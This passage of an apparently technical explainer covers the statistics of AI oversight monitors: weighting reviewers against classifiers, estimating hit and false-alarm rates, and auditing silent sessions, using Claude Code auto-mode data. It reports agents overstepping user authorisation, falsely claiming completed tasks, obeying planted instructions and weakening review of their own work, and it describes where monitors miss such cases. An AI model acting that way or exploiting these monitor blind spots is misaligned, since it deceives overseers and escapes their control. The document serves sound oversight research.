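| r | Best weights, reviewer : monitor | Pair's d', best weights | Pair's d', weights 1 : 3 | Pair's d', equal weights |
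|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 3 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| 0.1 | 1 : 4.1 | 3.08 | 3.07 | 2.70 |
| 0.2 | 1 : 7 | 3.03 | 2.99 | 2.58 |
| 0.3 | 1 : 27 | 3.00 | 2.91 | 2.48 |
| 1/3 | 0 : 1 | 3.00 | 2.89 | 2.45 |

At r = 0.3, the best weight for the reviewer's impression is only 1/27 of the weight for the monitor's score, and at r = 1/3 it is zero. In general, the weaker party's best weight reaches zero when r equals the weaker d' divided by the stronger d'. If the pair keeps weighting the reviewer's impression and the monitor's score 1 to 3, it does worse than the monitor alone once r exceeds about 0.19.

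*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the weight disappears. In its model, each party's evidence is a collection of cues, and d' squared is proportional to the number of cues. A monitor with a d' of 3 therefore has nine cues for every one that a reviewer with a d' of 1 has. If the reviewer's cue is among those nine, r is exactly 1/3, and the reviewer has no evidence that the monitor lacks.

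The correlation can be even higher if something that isn't evidence misleads both the monitor and the reviewer. The best weight for the reviewer is then negative, because a session this reviewer finds suspicious probably has some misleading feature that also raised the monitor's score. The pair should therefore discount the score a little. At r = 0.5, this improves the pair's result only from 3 to 3.06. A company would have to know r very well to benefit, so in practice it makes sense not to let the weight go below zero.

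If a reviewer and a monitor are equally good, their readings deserve equal weight however correlated their errors are, but the more correlated the errors, the weaker the evidence from their agreement. Suppose each has a d' of 2, and a session looks to both like an average bad one. If their errors are independent, the two readings together multiply the odds that the session is bad by 55. At a correlation of r = 0.5 they multiply the odds by 14, and at r = 1 by only 7, the same as either reading alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes people who mistake this kind of agreement for independent corroboration, which economists call correlation neglect.

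Correlation neglect can leave a person worse off than having no AI help. According to Kong and colleagues, an AI can harm someone who neglects the correlation but otherwise gives its evidence full weight if that person already has more than half of the AI's cues. If the person already has 90% of them, the AI does harm unless its d' squared is at least 80% of the person's. Trusting such an AI too little can reduce the harm, because the person then double-counts the shared cues less.

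A weaker reviewer with different blind spots may therefore be more useful than a better one who shares the monitor's. Hays cites a suggestion to this effect by Hogarth, who studied groups in the 1970s. If the monitor has a d' of 3, adding a reviewer with a d' of 0.8 and independent errors raises the combined d' to 3.10, while adding a reviewer with a d' of 1 whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the monitor's leaves it at 3.00.

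Hays tested the model on eight students, who worked alone and in groups of up to seven. They had about a third of a second to judge a display of nine gauges. In some conditions, he created a correlation of 0.25 by showing members some of the same gauge values. As the model predicts, groups with correlated information did worse. When some members had more reliable displays than others, the groups gave those members more weight.

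### How much do people and models overlap?

Tan and colleagues compared which images each person or model got right. The correlation between people and any single model was 0.26 to 0.34, while among the four models it was 0.66 to 0.84. All four models missed the same 39% of the synthetic images, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. The models came from three developers, so buying a second monitor from another company may add less protection than it seems to.

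One synthetic image showed burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve the two together, but all four models relied on lighting and texture and classified it as real with high confidence.

These correlations cannot be used directly as r in the formulas, because they describe whether answers were correct across real and synthetic images together, while r describes the noise within each group. They still suggest that a person is more likely than another model to catch what a model misses. However, on 15% of images, most people and most models were both wrong.

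Kong and colleagues instead estimated overlap from an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions with a language model's help. People already had about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of the evidence from Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. Averaged over both models, the overlap was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. A reviewer's overlap with a monitor could also vary with the kind of work. Low overlap doesn't guarantee that the person has much to add. In the example with nine cues, the reviewer had only 11% of the monitor's evidence and was still redundant.

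Monitors also make some errors that a reviewer could easily repeat. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that claim to have finished a task when the records show otherwise, such as an agent that reports a refund it never issued. Language models judged from the transcripts whether the agents had succeeded. Confident closing language made their ratings 0.27 to 0.36 points more favourable, whatever had happened. A reviewer who reads the same closing message may well believe it too, but checking the database for the refund provides evidence that the message cannot distort. Giving reviewers such evidence reduces the overlap between their errors and the monitor's, even if the monitor does not improve.

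### What 1,053 testers and a classifier caught

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides direct evidence on whether a monitor and a human reviewer share blind spots. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user to approve commands one by one. In auto mode, a classifier checks the commands instead and blocks those it classifies as too dangerous. To compare human review with the classifier, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The classifier judged the same commands.

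| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 14% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier caught (137 of 937) but only 5% of those that it missed (6 of 116). If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of those 116. Some commands were probably harder for both to detect as dangerous.

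Fitting the standard model to these counts gives a correlation of about 0.28 between the testers' evidence and the classifier's. This estimate depends heavily on six commands, so the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.4. The shared errors mattered less than the testers' low hit rate. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught only ten more of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If they had also stopped half of all commands, they would have caught 58.

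The testers' hit rate also fell during a session, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. A weight that suits a reviewer in the first hour may therefore be wrong by the third, even if the monitor hasn't changed. Hit rates alone can't show whether tired testers became worse at recognising danger or more willing to approve everything.

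Two gaps in the study limit its use for setting weights. The testers never saw the classifier's alerts, so the results don't show how they would have judged a flagged command. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate for the testers, which leaves their d' unknown. With a hit rate of 14%, their d' would be about 0.2 if they rejected 10% of harmless commands, about 0.8 if they rejected 3% (the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code's ordinary users reject), and about 2 if they rejected 0.1%.

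The best weights differ greatly across this range. If the classifier has a d' of 3 and the correlation is 0.28, a tester with a d' of 0.2 or 0.8 should get no weight, while one with a d' of 2 should get almost half as much as the classifier. The classifier is the same in each case, so a company could not work out how much weight to give its score from its sensitivity alone. The company would also need to know how often reviewers object to harmless commands, and how often they and the classifier misjudge the same commands.

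## What can labelled trials establish about a monitor?

The weights in the previous sections were calculated as if the monitor's error rates were known. In practice, a company has to estimate these rates from labelled trials, in which it records the monitor's output on cases it knows to be bad or harmless. It estimates H from the bad cases and F from the harmless ones. Bad cases are usually scarce, so the company often knows F much more precisely than H.

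Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports such a test, from March 2026, of the auto mode classifier. The classifier has two stages. A fast filter first answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it says yes, a second stage considers the same action again, this time with chain-of-thought reasoning, and makes the final decision. Anthropic used three sets of cases:

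| Cases | Number | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting remote branches when the user only asked it to clean up old ones. The 52 examples come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

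### From counts to rates

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means about nine misses. A classifier with a true miss rate of 12% or 25% could easily produce the same count. A 95% confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

The textbook method takes the observed rate q and adds and subtracts 1.96√[q(1 − q)/n], where n is the number of cases. Here it gives 7% to 28%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that this method is unreliable, especially for rates near 0 or 1. If the true rate is 0.5%, a realistic false-alarm rate for a monitor, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79% of the time with 592. Coverage drops because, with the extra case, the interval calculated from one observed false alarm no longer reaches 0.5%.

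Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found similar problems in simulated tests of language models. With 100 cases, the textbook 95% interval captured the true rate 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every case right, the interval shrinks to a single point, as though there were no uncertainty left. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is:

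[q + k²/2n ± k√(q(1 − q)/n + k²/4n²)] / (1 + k²/n), with k = 1.96

The Wilson interval for nine misses in 52 cases is 9.4% to 29.7%, so the hit rate could be from about 70% to 91%. The interval is 4.4% to 7.3% for the 57 misses among the 1,000 synthetic attempts, and 0.29% to 0.54% for the roughly 40 false alarms among 10,000 real actions.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is more cautious than the Wilson interval. It excludes a possible true rate only if, at that rate, the probability of a count at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, would be below 2.5%. For the 52 cases it gives 8.2% to 30.3%. Over repeated trials, the interval would contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than it needs to be. It suits a company that has to promise an upper limit on misses, while the Wilson interval is better for everyday estimates.

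A company needs about four times as many cases to halve the width of an interval. With 208 overeager actions and the same share of misses, the Wilson interval would be 13% to 23%.

All these intervals assume that the cases are independent. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of reading tests with several questions per passage, where a model may find a whole passage easy or hard. Synthetic attacks can cluster similarly if many are variations on one idea. Suppose 1,000 attempts consist of 50 groups of 20, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2. They provide about as much information as 208 independent attempts, and the interval for a miss rate of 5.7% widens to roughly 3% to 10%.

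Repeated runs on the same cases don't help much either. The first stage's 6.6% miss rate corresponds to 3.4 misses out of 52, so it is probably an average over several runs. More runs would make that average steadier, but they would not show how the classifier handles actions outside those 52.

An interval also doesn't account for errors from how a company uses its cases. Anthropic used the 52 overeager actions both to tune the first stage and to compare designs, which tends to make the measured miss rate lower than the rate on new actions.

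### From rates to d'

With H at 0.827 and F at 0.004, the classifier has a d' of 0.94 + 2.65, or about 3.6, and a criterion c of about 0.86. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, compared three ways to estimate the uncertainty in d'. The simplest is a formula that Gourevitch and Galanter published in 1967:

variance of d' ≈ H(1 − H) / [N_bad φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N_harmless φ(z(F))²]

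N_bad and N_harmless are the numbers of bad and harmless cases, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point. The curve is low in its tails, so a small error in a rate near 0 or 1 becomes a large error in z.

For Anthropic's test, the first term is 0.042 and the second is 0.003. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 0.21, which gives a 95% interval for d' of roughly 3.2 to 4.0. The 52 bad cases account for 94% of the variance. Ten times as many harmless cases would barely change the standard error, while four times as many bad cases would cut it to about 0.12.

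The formula is unreliable when trials are few and one of the rates is extreme. Suero and colleagues simulated 100,000 experiments for each of 72 combinations of sensitivity, criterion and number of trials. The worst case had 30 trials of each kind, a true d' of 3 and a criterion away from the midpoint. The formula then overestimated the variance by 140% on average. One of the two error rates in that case was about 2%, so a typical experiment would contain at most one such error. Anthropic's test has about nine misses and 40 false alarms, so this problem should be much smaller there.

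For small tests, Suero and colleagues recommend a method that Miller published in 1996. It calculates d' for every possible count of hits and false alarms, then takes the variance of those values, weighting each value by the probability of its counts. In the simulations, its average estimate was never more than 18% off.

A monitor that makes no false alarms in a test causes a different difficulty, because z(0) is minus infinity and d' becomes infinite. The log-linear correction avoids this by adding half an event to every count and one case to every total:

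H = (hits + 0.5) / (N_bad + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (N_harmless + 1)

Another correction changes only the extreme counts, replacing 0 with 0.5 and N with N − 0.5. Suero and colleagues chose it, although the log-linear version had performed better in an earlier simulation.

Neither correction can supply information missing from the test. Suppose a monitor catches 40 of 50 bad cases and flags none of 50 harmless ones. The log-linear correction gives a d' of 3.2. If the monitor had instead flagged none of 500 harmless cases, d' would be 3.9. Part of this increase comes from the larger test, so a company that reports a corrected d' should report the counts too.

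The choice of bad cases matters as much as their number. The same classifier has a d' of 4.2, with a standard error of 0.08, when measured on the synthetic leaks instead of the overeager actions. This estimate is more precise, but it describes a different kind of bad behaviour. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, the classifier missed 11% of another set of dangerous commands. Combining these sets would give a miss rate that depended mainly on how many cases of each kind Anthropic happened to have.

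H and F also come from different sources in this test. The bad cases are actions that somebody noticed and objected to, while the harmless ones are mostly ordinary work. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It may well make the opposite mistake and block risky commands that users have authorised. If it blocked 5% of harmless commands that overwrite shared code, rather than 0.4%, an alert on such a command would have a weight of about 17, compared with about 200 for actions in general.

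### What a full ROC curve adds

The standard model's assumption of equal spreads can distort a comparison between monitors, as Anthropic's two stages show. On the synthetic leaks, d' is 3.5 for the first stage and 4.2 for both stages together. Under the standard model, the first stage would have missed about 21% of the leaks if its threshold had been raised until F fell to 0.4%. The two stages together miss 5.7%, so the second stage seems to make better use of the evidence.

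Unequal spreads could also explain this. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, plotting z(H) against z(F) for every threshold gives a straight line. Its slope, s, is the spread of the harmless scores divided by the spread of the bad ones. With equal spreads s is 1, but if the bad scores vary more, s is smaller and the hit rate falls more slowly as the threshold rises. If s were about 0.4, raising the first stage's threshold would be enough to match the performance of both stages together.

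*LLMs as Signal Detectors* measured such slopes in three language models answering factual questions. Each model's confidence in its answer served as the score, with correct answers in the place of bad cases. In 168,000 trials at seven settings of temperature, a parameter that controls how random a model's answers are, every slope was below 1. Most were between 0.5 and 0.85. If Anthropic's first stage had a slope of 0.52, raising its threshold would make it miss about 8% of the leaks, not 21%. Much of the second stage's apparent advantage could therefore come from the wrong model of the scores. (Slopes for trivia answers may not apply to monitors, of course.)

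To settle the question, a company can record the monitor's score for every trial and calculate H and F at many thresholds. This gives the full ROC curve, from which it can estimate the slope. It can then replace d' with a version that allows for unequal spreads:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s z(F)]

When s is 1, d_a equals the usual d'. Under this model, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is Φ(d_a/√2), where Φ is the share of a normal curve below a given value. The three monitors below all have a d_a of 2.9 and an AUROC of 98%.

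| Slope | H when F = 0.1% | H when F = 2% | H when F = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 70% | 88% | 97% |
| 1 | 42% | 80% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 73% | 99% |

If the company can tolerate flagging only one harmless case in a thousand, the first monitor catches four times as many bad cases as the third.

Even the unequal-spread model can fit badly. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, d_a for one language model was 1.7 to 2.2 with one way of grouping the scores and 1.5 to 1.6 with the other. A company that uses only one threshold can avoid this problem by measuring H and F directly at that threshold. It needs a model of the curve only to predict H and F at other thresholds.

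### High AUROC, few detections

AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that flag far more harmless cases than anyone could review. A monitor that scores every bad case above 95% of harmless cases but below the other 5% has an AUROC of 0.95, yet it catches nothing at any threshold that flags fewer than 5% of harmless cases.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found large gaps of this kind in tests of probes, which read a model's internal activity. In each test, Gao used one set of harmless cases to choose a threshold for a given false-alarm budget, then measured detection on other cases. The table shows results for monitors that combine a probe with the visible text, with actual false-alarm rates in brackets.

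| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Harmless cases used to set the threshold | Detected with a 5% budget | Detected with a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 69 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Whether a model will refuse | 0.935 | 372 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.799 | 100 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20%) |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

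In the test with planted instructions, another version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts, but with a 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and therefore labelled the test as having too little support.

A higher AUROC doesn't always mean better detection at the threshold in use. When Gao trained the refusal probe to do well at false-alarm rates below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But with the false-alarm limit set at 10%, it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. The result was exploratory, and a similar attempt at a 5% limit made detection much worse.

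Some of the missed detections are due to a strict threshold rather than a poor curve. The monitor for high-stakes requests used only 0.7% of its 5% false-alarm budget because Gao required 95% confidence that the true rate was within the budget, and with only 69 harmless cases, that required a very strict threshold.

The smallest number of cases that can support such a guarantee follows from a short argument. Set the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. If the true false-alarm rate at that threshold is above 5%, then all m cases happened to fall in the lower 95% of harmless scores. The chance of this is at most 0.95^m, which first drops below 5% when m is 59. In general:

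m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − budget)

| False-alarm budget | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With only 23 harmless cases, the monitor for web agents could not meet even the 10% budget. Gao's procedure therefore raised no alarms, and Gao did not count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

A threshold set with the minimum number of harmless cases is valid, but it catches fewer bad sessions than the false-alarm budget allows. With 59 harmless cases, the threshold is their highest score, and on average only 1/60 of harmless cases, or 1.7%, will score above it. At that false-alarm rate, the invented company's monitor, with a d' of 2.9, catches about 78% of bad sessions, compared with about 89% at a rate of 5%. More harmless cases would let the company lower the threshold and use more of its budget. The guarantee also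 assumes that future harmless cases resemble those in the trials. This was not true for the planted instructions, where a 10% budget led to 20% false alarms.

### Rates per step and rates per task

A trial should count cases in the same unit that reviewers will see, because false alarms on single steps add up over a task. If the monitor has a false-alarm rate of F per step and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task of n steps is:

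1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

Gao uses the example of a 5% false-alarm rate per step, which becomes 40% over ten steps and 64% over twenty if the errors are independent. If they aren't, the rate over ten steps could be anywhere from 5%, when the same tasks trigger the monitor at every step, to 50%, when no task triggers it more than once. A company therefore can't work out from the rate per step alone how many tasks its reviewers will have to examine.

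If errors were independent, the 0.4% per-action false-alarm rate of Anthropic's classifier would produce at least one false alarm in about a third of harmless sessions with 100 checked actions. This is tolerable in Claude Code because a blocked agent usually finds another way to continue, and Claude Code asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If every block went to a reviewer, the same rate would create much more work for people.

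### Turning an uncertain estimate into a weight

A reviewer needs a single weight for an alert, even if the company knows H and F only roughly. The chance of an alert on a bad case is then the average of H over all its plausible values, and the chance of an alert on a harmless case is the average of F. So the weight of one alert is:

expected H / expected F

For silence, the likelihood ratio is (1 − expected H) / (1 − expected F). The rule applies when the uncertainties in H and F are independent, for example because the two estimates come from separate trials. For a single alert, it holds even if the errors in the two estimates are related, as long as they are independent of whether this case is bad.

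The correct weight is the average H divided by the average F, not the average of H/F. Suppose the invented company's monitor has an H of 0.80, and its F is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9%. The two possible weights are 800 and about 20.5, which average about 410. But F averages 2%, so the company should still expect 199 false alarms alongside 40 hits in its 10,000 sessions. The correct weight is therefore 0.80/0.02, or 40.

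The expected rates depend partly on what the company believed before the trials. If it considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, as in the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, then after S events in N cases the expected rate is:

(S + 1) / (N + 2)

A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. It gives the estimate (S + 0.5)/(N + 1), the same as the log-linear correction.

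The published rates gave an alert from the o4-mini judge in StepShield a weight of 98. The judge had caught 95 of 108 rogue agents and raised one false alarm on 108 harmless records. With the first formula, expected H is 96/110 and expected F is 2/110, so the weight is 48. The Jeffreys prior gives 64. Because the weight depends this heavily on the starting assumption, the company needs more harmless trials before relying on it.

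Anthropic's test gives a more stable answer because it produced about 40 false alarms. The weight of an alert is about 207 using the observed rates and 199 using the expected ones. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, an alert would raise the chance that an action was overeager to about 17%. Silence has a weight of about 0.19 and would lower that chance to roughly one in 5,400.

The standard error of d' is a poor guide to which of these weights needs more data. The 52 bad cases account for almost all the uncertainty in d', but the uncertainty in an alert's weight comes more from F. The alert's weight runs from about 175 to 225 across the Wilson interval for H, and from about 150 to 280 across the interval for F. The 52 cases matter far more for the weight of silence, which could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.30, so the company knows that weight much less precisely than the alert's.

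Forensic scientists have debated whether to attach a measure of uncertainty to a likelihood ratio. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty*, object to giving the ratio its own probability distribution. Their *Rejoinder* (2016) explains that the ratio's denominator is already a probability that expresses the scientist's uncertainty. *Uncertainty and LR* (2016) also favours likelihood ratios but disagrees on this point. The single weight is enough for a reviewer with one alert. The company also needs the range, because it has to decide whether to run more trials and because the simple rule no longer works for several alerts.

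### Several alerts from one monitor

Suppose an agent runs two sessions with the same setup, so that either both are bad or both are harmless, and StepShield's o4-mini judge flags both. If H and F were known exactly and the two outputs were otherwise independent, the reviewer could multiply the weights. But if the judge's false-alarm rate is higher than the company thinks, both alerts are weaker. The correct combined weight is:

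expected H² / expected F²

For two alerts, the calculation squares the rates before averaging them. With the expected rates above, the first alert has a weight of 96/2 = 48, the second 97/3 ≈ 32, and a third would have 98/4 = 24.5. Two alerts together therefore multiply the odds by about 1,550, rather than 48 × 48 ≈ 2,300. The second alert counts for less because, if the first was false, a high false-alarm rate becomes more likely. For Anthropic's classifier, the weight would fall only from 199 for the first alert to 195 for the second, because the larger test leaves much less uncertainty about its false-alarm rate.

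Repeated judgements of the same session also provide less information than independent ones, because a language model that misreads a transcript once may misread it the same way on every run. This is true even if the company knows the model's average error rates perfectly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) proposes a beta-binomial model for this situation, in which each item has its own chance of a yes, which varies around the average for items of its type. If repeated judgements have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten runs is about as informative as the average of two independent runs.

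Taking a majority vote over repeated runs won't necessarily help. The smallest model in that study accepted about 88% of the items it should have accepted, but also 79% of those it should have rejected. Even if its runs were independent, a majority vote over many of them would accept nearly everything. The number of accept votes would be more useful, since out of 100 runs, an item that should be accepted would get about 88 and one that should be rejected would get about 79. These counts become harder to tell apart the more the runs repeat the same mistakes.

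## Where do labelled cases come from when bad behaviour is rare?

Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions to test its classifier on, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone then has to capture and label it. At the invented company, a reviewer reading sessions at random would have to read about 200 to find each bad one. Companies therefore also collect bad cases in other ways, and each way affects the hit rate they measure.

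| Source of bad cases | Main cost | Likely effect on the measured H |
|---|---|---|
| Logged incidents | Waiting for incidents to happen | Too high if the log holds mostly conspicuous cases, too low if it holds mostly cases that got past the monitor |
| Planted cases | Building realistic cases and hiding them in live work | Too high if the cases look staged |
| Synthetic cases | Little per case | Too high or too low, depending on how hard the designers made them |
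| Random audits of live traffic | Reading many harmless sessions | Correct on average if the labels are right, but very imprecise |

### Incidents that people report

Logged incidents are real cases of bad behaviour, but a log contains only the ones somebody noticed. If the monitor's own alerts led people to most of them, the monitor will seem to catch nearly everything.

Reports that employees make independently of the monitor are a better test. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. A reader of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by an OpenAI employee, objected that such reports are "a pretty low bar" for testing a monitor. Behaviour that a busy employee notices is probably easier to detect than behaviour nobody notices. The number of reports also matters, because if there were 20,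 a monitor that misses 14% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of catching them all.

Even so, employee reports can show that a monitor is worse than it seems. Suppose the invented company's employees report 12 bad sessions and the monitor flagged 11 of them. If the monitor catches the bad sessions that employees notice at least as often as the ones they miss, its overall hit rate is at most 11/12, or 92%, apart from sampling error. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove a general version of this for several AI agents that select items for human review. The overlap between the agents' finds sets an upper limit on recall, but it cannot raise the lower limit, because there may be bad cases that none of them can detect. The upper limit fails if the agents specialise in different kinds of case.

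### Planted and synthetic cases

Many airports plant known cases in live work through a practice called threat image projection. While an officer screens baggage, software sometimes adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. The officer gets feedback, and the airport records the share of projected threats that each officer detects. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that real threats are so rare that officers would otherwise get almost no feedback. People also become less inclined to report threats when they rarely see any. Under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate must take more training and pass a test before they screen again.

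At the European airport in the study, officers detected 88% of projected threats. To find out how realistic these threats looked, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the images. About 34% had a visible flaw, such as a threat that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. If such images are easier to detect, 88% is too high an estimate for realistic threats. But even if officers caught every unrealistic threat, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. Most of the problems were in images of loose items in trays, 65% of which had one, compared with 8% of images of bags. An airport could get a more realistic measure by counting only the threats projected into bags, but it still wouldn't know whether real attackers' weapons are harder to detect than projected ones.

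A company can plant staged bad sessions among real ones in the same way. Anthropic similarly slipped a dangerous command into each paid tester's session. The staged action must not cause real harm, and the company must exclude planted sessions when estimating the base rate. A language-model monitor may also detect signs of staging, such as an implausible file name, which would make H too high. The company can check for this by asking reviewers to pick out the planted sessions from a mixed set. If they can, the monitor may be able to as well.

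Synthetic cases take less effort to produce because a company can generate them in bulk and run the monitor on them outside live work. They can be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Many of Anthropic's synthetic data leaks used obfuscation, which should have made them harder to detect, yet the classifier missed a smaller share of them than of the real overeager actions. It often missed the real actions because it misjudged whether the user had consented, and a generator that produces only clear violations would never test that judgement.

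Planted and synthetic cases also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that their designers thought of. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a method for finding other kinds, which looks for patterns in agents' actions without labelled examples of misbehaviour and ranks candidates for a person to examine. The paper measures success by how many actions the person has to read before finding a real problem. A company could use this method to add new kinds of case to its tests, but the cases found this way aren't a random sample, so the monitor's hit rate on them may differ from its overall H.

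### Why reviewing alerts cannot reveal the hit rate

Suppose the invented company's reviewers check all 239 alerts and nothing else. They find 40 bad sessions and 199 harmless ones, so they know exactly what share of the alerts is real. But H could be anywhere from 0.4%, if all 9,761 sessions without alerts were bad, to 100%, if none were. Chang and Zhang show that judging only flagged items leaves recall this uncertain even with unlimited data.

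If reviewers also check a few silent sessions and calculate H from the checked cases alone, the result is usually too high. Medical researchers call this verification bias, because doctors are more likely to follow up a positive test result with a check such as a biopsy than a negative one. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. Research that uses AI labels has a similar gap. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which examines a language model's labels for remote job postings, notes that validations usually report the share of flagged items that are correct, but seldom the share of true items that were flagged.

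The same gap affects *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study from the AI research organisation Transluce. A language model judged 8,600 real coding sessions. In one public data set, it found severe cases of agents weakening the review of their own work in 1.9% of sessions. A second model, told to be sceptical, rechecked every case the first called severe. This removes false alarms but cannot find cases the first model missed. If the first model caught only 60% of the severe cases and the second removed all the false alarms, the true rate would be about 3.2%. The study also compared the judge's results with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts. This can reveal misses, but only a few when severe cases are this rare.

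### The Begg-Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes proposed a simple correction, which assumes that the unchecked cases resemble the checked ones with the same test result. For a monitor, it is:

bad cases among alerts = number of alerts × share of checked alerts that are bad

bad cases among silent = number of silent cases × share of checked silent cases that are bad

corrected H = bad among alerts / (bad among alerts + bad among silent)

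*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. The correction scales the 50 up to about 67 and the 5 up to 50, which lowers the hit rate to 57%. It also lowers the false-alarm rate from 42% to 9%.

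The correction works only if the choice of which cases to check depends on the test result or other recorded information, and not directly on whether the case is bad. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, therefore repeat earlier advice to verify a random sample of the negatives. In their own prostate cancer data, 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests, and only one had a biopsy, because separate software had spotted a lesion on his scan. The correction would give the other 220 the same cancer status as this man, even though he was not chosen at random.

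Reviewers also need to check silent sessions as carefully as alerts. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look too accurate. If the company's reviewers read every alert closely but only skimmed the silent sessions, they might recognise only 5 of the 10 misses, even after going through all 9,761 sessions. The measured hit rate would then be 40/45, or 89%, rather than 80%.

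### Auditing 500 silent sessions

Suppose the reviewers check all 239 alerts and a random 500 of the silent sessions, and find no misses. The Begg-Greenes correction then gives an estimated hit rate of 100%. But if the 9,761 silent sessions contained 10 misses, a random sample of 500 would still have about a 59% chance of including none of them.

Under the "rule of three", if an event doesn't occur in n random cases, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce no events less than 5% of the time. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug-safety specialists use it to estimate an upper limit for the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial experienced, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

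Here, the limit is 3/500, or 0.6% of silent sessions. That allows up to about 59 misses, so the hit rate could be as low as 40/(40 + 59), or about 40%. Finding a miss or two wouldn't help much:

| Misses found in 500 silent sessions | Chance of this result | Corrected H | Lowest plausible H (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 100% | 41% |
| 1 | 32% | 67% | 30% |
| 2 | 8% | 51% | 25% |

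No possible sample result gives an estimate equal to the true hit rate of 80%, because each miss in the sample represents about 20 in the full set. To estimate the hit rate to within about ten percentage points, the reviewers would have to read about half of the sessions without alerts.

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in simulations of a screening programme with 5,000 patients, where 10% had the disease and 10% received a definitive test. The true area under the ROC curve was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. They calculate that the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from a fully verified study of 100 patients. In a real study of a test for cervical cancer, doctors found no false negatives and the corrected hit rate was 100%, but a single false negative would have reduced it to 70%.

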